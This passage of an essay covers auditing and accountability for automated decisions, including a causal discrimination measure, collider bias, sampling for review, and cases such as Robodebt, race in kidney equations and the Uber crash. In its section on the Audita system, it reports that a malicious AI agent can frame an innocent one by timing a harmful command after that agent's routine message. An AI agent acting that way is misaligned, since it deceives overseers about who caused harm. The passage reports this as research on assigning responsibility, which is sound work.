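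The paper also understates the size of the proof. It says an auditor needs about three hashes to check one of 10,000 records, but three is the number of levels in the tree. To recalculate a code made from 32 hashes, an auditor who has one of them needs the other 31, so a full three-level tree requires up to 93. With 10,000 records the top level has only ten branches, which reduces the maximum to 31 + 31 + 9 = 71. An ordinary tree that hashes records in pairs would need 14, so the wide tree makes proofs larger. The error has little practical importance, since 71 hashes take up about two kilobytes.

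### The Causal Harm Rate

The same system includes a measure of discrimination, based on path-specific effects. The Causal Harm Rate is the share of people whose decision would change if their protected trait changed along the barred pathways only:

Causal Harm Rate = people whose decision changes ÷ all people

If a lender bars only the direct pathway from sex to approval, the analyst changes the value of sex along that pathway for each applicant, leaves income and occupation as they are, and counts the decisions that change.

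The Causal Harm Rate counts flips in both directions. If a bias denies loans to ten women in a hundred and gives loans to ten others, women's approval rate doesn't change, but their Causal Harm Rate is 20%. On a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, Kareem and Çeliktaş report a Causal Harm Rate of 0.204 and a gap of 0.087 between men's and women's approval rates. They conclude that the ordinary fairness measure understates the harm. But the two numbers are hard to compare because they measure different things, and the first depends on a graph in which the researchers assumed a barred direct arrow.

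The researchers' main experiment uses 10,000 synthetic loan applicants, whose overall characteristics match figures from the Palestine Monetary Authority. In one version, the simulation directly penalises women. They measured the harm with the correct graph and with two wrong ones, and treated a rate above 0.05 as a violation.

| Graph used for the audit | Causal Harm Rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
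| Correct | 0.430 | Violation |
| Arrow from sex to the decision left out | 0.012 | No violation |
| False arrow added | 0.445 | Violation |

Leaving one arrow out of the causal graph makes the discrimination almost disappear from the audit, though the lender treats every applicant exactly as before. By definition, the analyst counts only effects that follow a barred pathway, and the graph no longer contains one. A wrong graph can therefore pass every signature and hash check in a tamper-proof log, and the lender that draws the graph has a motive to leave out that arrow.

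Two experts drew the graph for the experiment and agreed fairly well (0.81 for arrows and 0.74 for admissibility, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement does not protect against an expert who works for the lender. It would be better to include a direct arrow from every protected trait by default and use the data to check whether its effect is zero. In this experiment, at least, adding a false arrow did little damage. Rerunning the model with the recorded sex changed would also expose a direct effect, regardless of the lender's graph.

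Some of the paper's other numbers should be treated with caution. The paper reports a Causal Harm Rate of 0.386 for a version of the simulation that penalises applicants over 55. But sex does not influence age in the simulation's equations, so changing someone's sex should not affect that penalty. The 0.430 also looks too high. The lender approved 45% of men and 16% of women, so at most 45% of men could lose a loan by being treated as women. For the total to reach 43%, about 40% of women would have to gain a loan by being treated as men. Their approval rate would then be well above men's, even though the simulation gives women lower credit scores. The effect of the missing arrow does not depend on these values.

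### Tracing harm through several agents

When several AI agents share a task, their separate logs may not show which agent caused a bad result. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for this problem, designed mainly for factory and warehouse robots. Each agent signs every message it sends to another, lists the earlier messages it acted on, and states what effect the message should have. A hash tree seals the messages, and all interested parties hold the same root.

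After an accident, the software first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of remaining messages that made the difference and gives each agent a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 ÷ (messages changed + messages held fixed)

Suppose the benefits office used one agent to match travel records and another to check addresses, and each sent a payment agent a message to suspend the same honest claimant. Only removing both messages would prevent the suspension, so each agent gets a responsibility of 1/2. The software then reruns the events without the two messages to confirm the result. An agent can also be responsible for not sending a message it should have sent, such as an order to stop.

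An agent can cause harm without being at fault. Du and Chen show that a malicious agent can frame an innocent one by waiting for it to send a routine message before issuing a harmful command, which makes the message a genuine cause of the harm. Audita therefore classifies an agent as culpable only if it also breached a duty that someone had registered beforehand. This rule has the same weakness as a published graph, because Audita cannot detect the breach of a duty that nobody registered.

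In tests on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was about a third of that of a standard method, in which a language model reads the log and judges who was responsible. Audita also recovered the planted responsibility exactly in a set of simulated robot incidents, though Du and Chen built that test themselves. The guarantees depend on agents influencing each other only through recorded messages. If the two agents in the benefits office both read a database that a third agent had altered, Audita would miss that influence. Exact reruns also require software that stays unchanged, so an office that rents a model over the internet would get only a statistical check.

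### Why flagged claims mislead

A reviewer who reads only the suspicious cases can draw the wrong conclusions even from a complete and accurate log. At a 10% prior, the benefits office's 9,000 claims produce 1,530 mismatches.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular workers with a mismatch | 80 | 450 |
| Regular workers with a mismatch | 640 | 360 |
| Irregular workers' share of mismatched claims | 11% | 56% |
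| Irregular workers' share of all claims | 11% | 11% |

Irregular workers and other claimants commit fraud at the same rate, 10%. But a reviewer who reads only the mismatched claims finds that irregular workers make up 56% of the honest claimants and just 11% of the fraudulent ones, and could wrongly conclude that irregular workers are unusually honest. Fraud and irregular work both cause mismatches, so among mismatched claims, the absence of one cause makes the other more likely. Statisticians call this collider bias because, in a causal diagram, the arrows from the two causes meet at the mismatch.

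The log can also narrow over time. Under the newer graph, the office refers only regular workers with a mismatch, so it learns the true outcome only for them. If fraud among irregular workers doubled, the log of investigations would not change.

To correct this, the office has to investigate some claims that it has no reason to suspect. Suppose it investigates all 1,530 mismatched claims and a random tenth of the other 7,470. It should find about 720 frauds in the first group and 18 in the second. Each of the 18 represents ten frauds, so the estimated total is 720 + 180 = 900, or 10% of all claims. Because the sample is random, the estimate will vary, but it would usually fall between about 9.1% and 10.9%. The office can make this calculation only if the log records how it selected each claim and the claim's chance of being selected.

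The Horizon judgment shows a related difficulty in judging a process by its disputed decisions. When the Post Office found a discrepancy in a branch's accounts, it could issue a correction. Of the corrections involving the bank Santander that subpostmasters disputed, 77% stood. The Post Office's expert took this as a sign that the process worked well. The judge replied that about one in four had been wrong, and that anything below 90% accuracy was unacceptable. He was right to reject the expert's argument, but the 23% error rate applies only to disputed corrections. The rate for all corrections could be lower, because people mostly dispute the ones that look wrong. There could also be many wrong corrections that nobody knew enough to dispute. The judge considered overall figures on upheld disputes and on the value of wrong corrections necessary for assessing the process, but the Post Office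 had not kept them.

### How many records to draw

Suppose that 1% of the office's decisions contain an error, such as an outdated prior. If a reviewer draws n records at random from a large log, the chance of catching at least one error is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or 298.07, so the reviewer needs 299 records. Rarer errors require more records.

| Share of decisions with an error | Records needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
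|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a sample of 299 log records contains no errors, the log's error rate is unlikely to be above 1%, but a 1% rate in a system making a million decisions would still mean 10,000 errors. If the sample contains one error, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to about 1.9%, so it makes sense to draw more records.

The sample can also miss an error that affects a small group. Only about 33 of the 299 records would belong to irregular workers. If 1% of irregular workers' records were wrong and all the others were right, the chance of catching an error would be 28%. The reviewer would have to draw 299 records from irregular workers alone to raise that chance to 95%.

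These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every error they see. The office can test this by planting records with known errors in the sample, which work like the seed questions in Cooke's method. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors, they must review 373 records instead of 299.

### A review protocol

Random sampling should follow a fixed schedule, such as monthly, so that nobody can choose a convenient time. Some events should also trigger an immediate review: a change to the graph, the prior, the threshold or a data feed, a successful appeal, or a jump in the number of overrides. The office should set numerical triggers in advance. For example, the model gives regular workers with a mismatch a 64% probability of fraud, so the office should find about 128 frauds in 200 thorough investigations of such claims. A total outside the range 115 to 141 would be unlikely to occur by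 chance.

Reviewers should first read each case blind, seeing the inputs as they stood on the day but not the model's score, the caseworker's action or the outcome. They should write down their own decision and reasons before seeing the rest. Otherwise they may defer to the model, or judge a reasonable decision harshly because it turned out badly. Flagged and unflagged claims should be mixed together, as DWP's advance requests already are. If two reviewers disagree, a third can decide, but the office should keep all three answers because frequent disagreement may mean the rules are unclear.

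Someone must then have the power to act on what the reviewers find. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies need a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened. It warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. Once the EU duties apply, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights will have to suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator. The office can use the version numbers in the log to find every other claim that the same faulty prior affected, including those of people who never complained.

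Reviewers rarely need names. The office can replace them with codes, keep the key elsewhere and log each time someone opens a record, as Cobbe and colleagues recommend. Someone who knows most of a claimant's details could guess the rest, hash each guess and look for a matching hash, so the software should add a random secret value to each record before hashing it.

Checking for discrimination is harder, because the reviewer needs sensitive data that the model should perhaps not use. The July 2026 amendments let organisations that use AI systems, as well as those that build them, process data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict and document access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. They also may not pass the data to other parties, which on its face could prevent an outside auditor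 from seeing the records that would reveal a disparity. One solution is for the auditor to write the analysis and the organisation to run it and share only the totals, though the auditor then has to trust that the organisation ran it on the right data.

Different people need different parts of the log.

| Who | What they should see |
|---|---|
| Claimant | Their own full record, including the reason for any referral |
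| Internal reviewer | Sampled records without names, with the score and outcome hidden at first |
| Outside auditor | The same records, the selection probabilities and the access log |
| Regulator or equality body | Anything it needs for an investigation |
| Public | Graph versions, tree roots, error rates and the number of overrides |

The amended EU Act lets equality bodies seek documentation through the national authority that supervises AI products, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The Act's logging and retention articles give claimants no similar right to see the logs. Claimants may be able to request their own data under data protection law, but if they received only the inputs, without the prior, the threshold and the caseworker's reason, they could not redo even the simple calculation that began with odds of 1 to 9. If an office fears that publishing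 its threshold would help fraudsters, it has a reason to limit what the public sees, but a much weaker reason to withhold the full record from a person it has already investigated and cleared.

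## Who answers for a wrong assumption and who may change it

A decision log can show that an office used a wrong prior for a year. Accountability for that prior involves four separate questions: who had the authority to adopt it, who vouched for it, who is liable for the harm, and who may revise it. Saying that "the department" is accountable merges them. In the invented benefits office, the answers could easily be a minister, a statistician, the Treasury and the head of the fraud team.

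### Robodebt and the missing authority

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. A person's benefit depended on their earnings each fortnight, but the scheme relied on annual income figures from the tax office. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the payments, spread the annual figure evenly over the year and compared it with what the person had declared. If the two differed, the person had to disprove the debt or pay it.

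Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Averaging the year's income gives $500 for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200, the software calculates an overpayment of $150 a fortnight, or $1,950 in total, although the student owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, points out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

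Averaging was sometimes lawful. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) explains that officials had previously used it fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable. Legislation also allowed a form of averaging in defined circumstances. In June 2014, a DHS compliance team cited that provision as proof that legislation was "not a barrier" to averaging in general. The officers who defended this reading were not lawyers, and the commission called it a complete misunderstanding.

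The Department of Social Services (DSS), which had the legal expertise, obtained internal advice in 2014 that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. LSJ, an Australian law journal, reports no evidence that DSS passed the advice to DHS at the time. In early 2015, DSS did tell DHS that the plan would need a change in the law. DHS responded by deleting the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from its draft briefing for the minister. In March, the proposal went to a Cabinet committee with a promise of "no change to how income is assessed". The commission found that one senior official had intended to mislead Cabinet, but could not conclude that two other officers involved in the drafting had meant to.

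Only Parliament could have authorised the assumption, and ministers who relied on the Cabinet paper would not have known that anyone needed to ask.

### Who vouched for averaging

The scheme would have been unlawful even if averaging had been accurate, and an Act of Parliament permitting averaging would not have made the debts correct. In 2014 DHS compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% of them differed. That figure counts differences of any size, but it was a clear warning.

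Outside reviewers had several chances to stop the scheme. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, repeatedly questioned the use of averaging in 2016 and 2017. In March 2017 it found the method unlawful. Neither department had a system for applying such rulings beyond the individual case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in January 2017. According to LSJ, officials from both departments misled the Ombudsman, whose findings did not address legality. The government's defenders then cited those findings as independent support for the scheme.

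DSS's lawyers also came to defend averaging. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how they sought advice in September 2017 to justify the practice, when people were already questioning whether it was lawful. Advice sought for that purpose is poor evidence that an assumption is sound.

### What the government repaid

DHS stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, and in 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Counts of the people affected differ. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. LSJ reports about 430,000 reimbursed debts totalling more than $720 million, but one person could have several debts. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's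 *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, which may include people who received a demand but never paid.

Refunds did not cover the harm, which included hunger and suicides. A first class action produced about $112 million in compensation. After the commission uncovered new evidence, lawyers won a further settlement, which a court approved in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 claimants will share $475 million, an average of $3,800 each, and that the scheme, which was supposed to recover just over $1 billion, has cost the government more than $2.4 billion.

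Taxpayers bear that cost. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had left. An institution was therefore liable, while the people who had adopted and defended the assumption mostly faced damage to their careers and reputations.

### Reform since 2023

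The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions behind compliance measures, including their data sources, and give that record to the finance department so that it can test them. It also recommended that proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the point. Agencies, it said, should open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and the government should consider creating a body to audit automated decisions.

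Services Australia, which succeeded DHS, says the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations in full or in principle in November 2023. Legislation on automated decisions has been slower. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a federal initiative led by the Attorney-General. A separate bill from the independent MP Kate Chaney was before parliament in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Parliament moved much faster on compensation. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported a plan to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, and OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that a bill on them passed within about a week of its introduction.

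The documentation rule would have helped, since a finance official who saw the 95% figure might have asked questions, but it would not have stopped someone determined to leave averaging out of the paper.

### Taking race out of the kidney equation

American kidney medicine offers a better example of revision. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had more creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function. The equation used race as a proxy for whatever caused that difference. Some researchers suggested the cause was greater muscle mass, but the evidence was weak.

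The multiplier affected access to transplants. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size). A Black patient whose estimate was 18 without the multiplier had an official estimate of 20.9, and so could not start to build up waiting time until the disease got worse.

In September 2021, a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function without race. The two organizations could endorse the equation, but only the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network could change the transplant rules. It barred race-based estimates for kidney listing from July 2022. In January 2023, it gave hospitals a year to find Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral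 estimate and to apply for their waiting time to be backdated.

By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had been credited with an average of two more years of waiting time, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the system. Some of the 2,800 would have received one anyway, and the correction reordered the queue without adding kidneys. It came too late for people who had died waiting, and it depended on old laboratory results, so patients whose hospitals could not find them might get nothing.

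The new equation is a compromise, not simply a correction. Inker and colleagues (2021) developed it and compared its estimates with directly measured kidney function.

| Equation | Typical error for Black patients | Typical error for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

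The refitted equation makes errors of similar size in opposite directions for the two groups. Researchers can measure those errors from data, but somebody still had to decide that this distribution was preferable. Equations that also use cystatin C, a blood protein, reduce the gap between the groups, and the task force recommended using it more widely.

### Counting five years of life

The UK's liver-allocation score contains an assumption that no measurement could have supplied. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the country's organ allocation, has offered many livers to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score:

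score = expected days alive with a transplant − expected days alive without one

Both terms cover only the next five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 27 years and the older one 11. Over five years, the younger patient gains 2 and the older one 4, so the older patient gets the liver.

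Attia and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, modelled the score with data from Edinburgh's transplant unit. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317 days, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups had about equally severe liver disease. Predicted survival with a transplant was nearly the same in both groups, at roughly 1,600 of a possible 1,826 days. The scores differed because predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. The five-year limit is therefore only part of the explanation. The critics also suspect that biased waiting-list data distort the predictions of survival without a transplant.

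Defenders of the scheme can answer such criticism by pointing to its results. Allen and colleagues (2024), who helped to develop it, report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years and that survival after joining the list improved. This is good evidence that the scheme is better than the one it replaced, but little evidence about the horizon, because two years of data would not show the decades of life a young patient loses.

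A short horizon is reasonable on technical grounds because longer predictions need longer follow-up and are less certain. But a committee that counts only the first five years of survival is also judging whose future years matter. NHS Blood and Transplant has the authority to make and revise that judgement, with advice from a specialist group. It should justify the choice to patients separately from the accuracy of the survival model. It could start by showing how the ranking changes with a ten-year horizon.

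### When an actuary cannot endorse an assumption

Builders often have to use assumptions that somebody else chose. Actuaries have a written rule for this. Under Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41, as the US Actuarial Standards Board adopted it in 2010, a report should identify who is responsible for each material assumption. If the report names no one, the actuary who issued it is responsible.

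When the law sets an assumption, the actuary must name the law, describe the assumption and state that the report follows the law. When another party, such as a pension fund's board, sets an assumption, the actuary can use it without further comment if it does not conflict significantly with what the actuary considers reasonable. Otherwise, an actuary who disclaims responsibility for the assumption must disclose what it is, who set it and why. The actuary must also disclose either that the assumption conflicts significantly with their own judgement, or that they could not assess it because doing so would take substantial extra work or expertise they lack.

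A fund that owes $100 million in 20 years needs about $26 million today if it expects to earn 7% a year, but $38 million if it expects 5%. If the board insists on 7% and the actuary considers that unreasonable, readers of the report should learn about the disagreement.

A similar rule would suit model builders. If the fraud team told a builder to use a 10% prior taken from claims that staff already suspected, the builder would have to record that the team chose the prior and that it is unreasonable for claims in general. In Robodebt, such a note would have put the 95% figure next to the assumption. The default rule may be even more useful, because it makes builders responsible for every unattributed assumption, which gives them a strong reason to ask where each one came from.

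Actuarial practice would not carry over easily to the people who build decision models. Actuaries belong to a profession that can discipline them, whereas a builder who objects to an assumption may answer only to an employer. Builders also often miss the assumptions that matter most, such as the idea that a staff refusal means fraud, because nobody wrote them down. "Unable to assess" could become standard wording, so an office should treat it as a reason to find another reviewer before using the model. Disclosing an assumption also doesn't, on its own, change it.

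### Liability of providers and users

Robodebt's victims could sue the government because it had made the decisions itself. Liability is harder to place when one organisation supplies the model and another uses it. Suppose a vendor supplies the benefits office with a model that has that 10% prior, and the office applies it to all claims. The office made the mistake if the vendor disclosed that the prior came from suspicious claims, but much of the fault is the vendor's if it described the prior as the general fraud rate. A contract between them can divide the cost, but it does not bind the claimant, who has not signed it.

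The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a family whose benefit stopped because of a bad prior would usually have to rely on other law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against the software company Workday on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

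### Three graphs of one crash

Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal Models*, argue that a causal graph can settle who is accountable only within a social setting that gives the graph its meaning. Their example is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The software misclassified her, the safety driver was distracted, and Uber had disabled the emergency brake supplied with the car.

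They draw three graphs. In one, the driver can change the car's path directly. In another, the driver's input goes through the software, and in the last, the driver has no influence. The first might be written as:

path changes = software acts OR brake acts OR driver acts

The last graph omits "driver acts", so in it the driver could not have prevented the crash and cannot be accountable for it. Mathematics can be used to work out what follows from each graph, but not to decide which one to use. Poechhacker and Kacianka conclude that the choice depends on which graph reflects the experience and norms of the people it is meant to serve, and that those people should debate the choice. They expect insurers and carmakers to prefer graphs that include the driver.

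They are right that no graph contains a rule about who owes an explanation to whom, but they give agreement too much weight. Whether the driver could steer or brake is a fact about the car that an engineer can test, and a community that agreed on the wrong graph would blame the wrong party. Robodebt's compliance team, for example, shared a mistaken understanding of how debts arose. Public debate is better suited to deciding what a driver should have to do, or whether a company may rely on a bored human as its last safeguard.

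### Four meanings of accountability

*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) uses causal graphs to compare definitions of accountability. All of them involve an agent whose action influences an outcome, often indirectly, but they differ in what else they require.

| Definition | Requirement | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Lindberg | The agent must explain decisions on request, and a principal can punish a failure to explain | The statistician must justify the prior whenever the director asks |
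| Bovens | The agent must explain their conduct to a forum that can question and judge it, with possible consequences | A parliamentary committee can criticise the choice of prior |
| Hall | The agent believes that someone may evaluate their actions | The statistician knows that auditors check some priors at random |
| RACI, a management chart | Several people may do the work, but only one answers for it; others give advice or receive information | One official approves the prior after consulting lawyers and caseworkers |

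The comparison makes vague promises easier to test, because people can reasonably ask an office that calls its model accountable which row it means. Kacianka treats causal influence as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, so someone whose actions could not have changed an outcome cannot be accountable for it. By that test, an auditor who can neither stop a model nor persuade anyone else to stop it is accountable for the quality of the audit but not for the harm.

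The graphs also don't show whether an explanation is true. DHS and DSS gave the Ombudsman a misleading account of Robodebt, and the Post Office gave subpostmasters a misleading account of Horizon.

### Splitting the work between experts, lawyers and auditors

Even when each part of a specification has an owner, there may be nobody to blame for a bad outcome. Kacianka (2022) gives an example in *Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Fish in a river die if companies dump more than 80 kilograms of a pollutant. One company has permission to dump 100 kilograms and does so, while another has no permission and dumps nothing. Both keep their commitments, but the fish die. Kacianka blames someone for a bad outcome only if they broke a commitment and keeping it would have prevented the outcome, so here nobody is to blame.

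The same thing could happen in the benefits office. Experts choose a fraud prior of 5.2% from a range they can defend. Lawyers confirm that the office may use income mismatches, a manager sets the referral threshold at 30%, and an auditor finds the paperwork complete. Everyone has done their assigned job, but nobody was assigned to check the combined result. The prior is just high enough for the office to refer everyone with a mismatch, including about 950 honest people in every 10,000 claims.

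The real cases suggest that dividing responsibility works when each handover is explicit. In the kidney reform, professional societies recommended the correction, the transplant network decided to adopt it, and hospitals carried it out. Each step was public. In Robodebt, one department had the legal expertise and another ran the project, so a warning could get lost between them. Requiring every specialist to endorse the whole model, as earthquake studies do, reduces this risk.

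The benefits office could therefore keep the specialists but add one official who answers for the combined effect of their choices. Before approving the model, that official should see how many honest people it would refer. The official should also be able to suspend it. Who may revise an assumption can then depend on its type. Statisticians could update the prior from a new random sample if a reviewer agrees and they recalculate referrals, much as hazard studies follow set procedures for updates. A change to the threshold would go back to the official. A new pathway from a protected trait would need legal approval, and an assumption that contradicts the statute would have to go to the legislature.

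Naming one person is also risky, because that person may have the title without the power. Kacianka notes that keeping a human in the loop can let a system make wrong decisions "without clear accountability of the manufacturer". After the Arizona crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had failed to watch the road, but had not designed the software, disabled the emergency brake or decided that one person in the car was enough.
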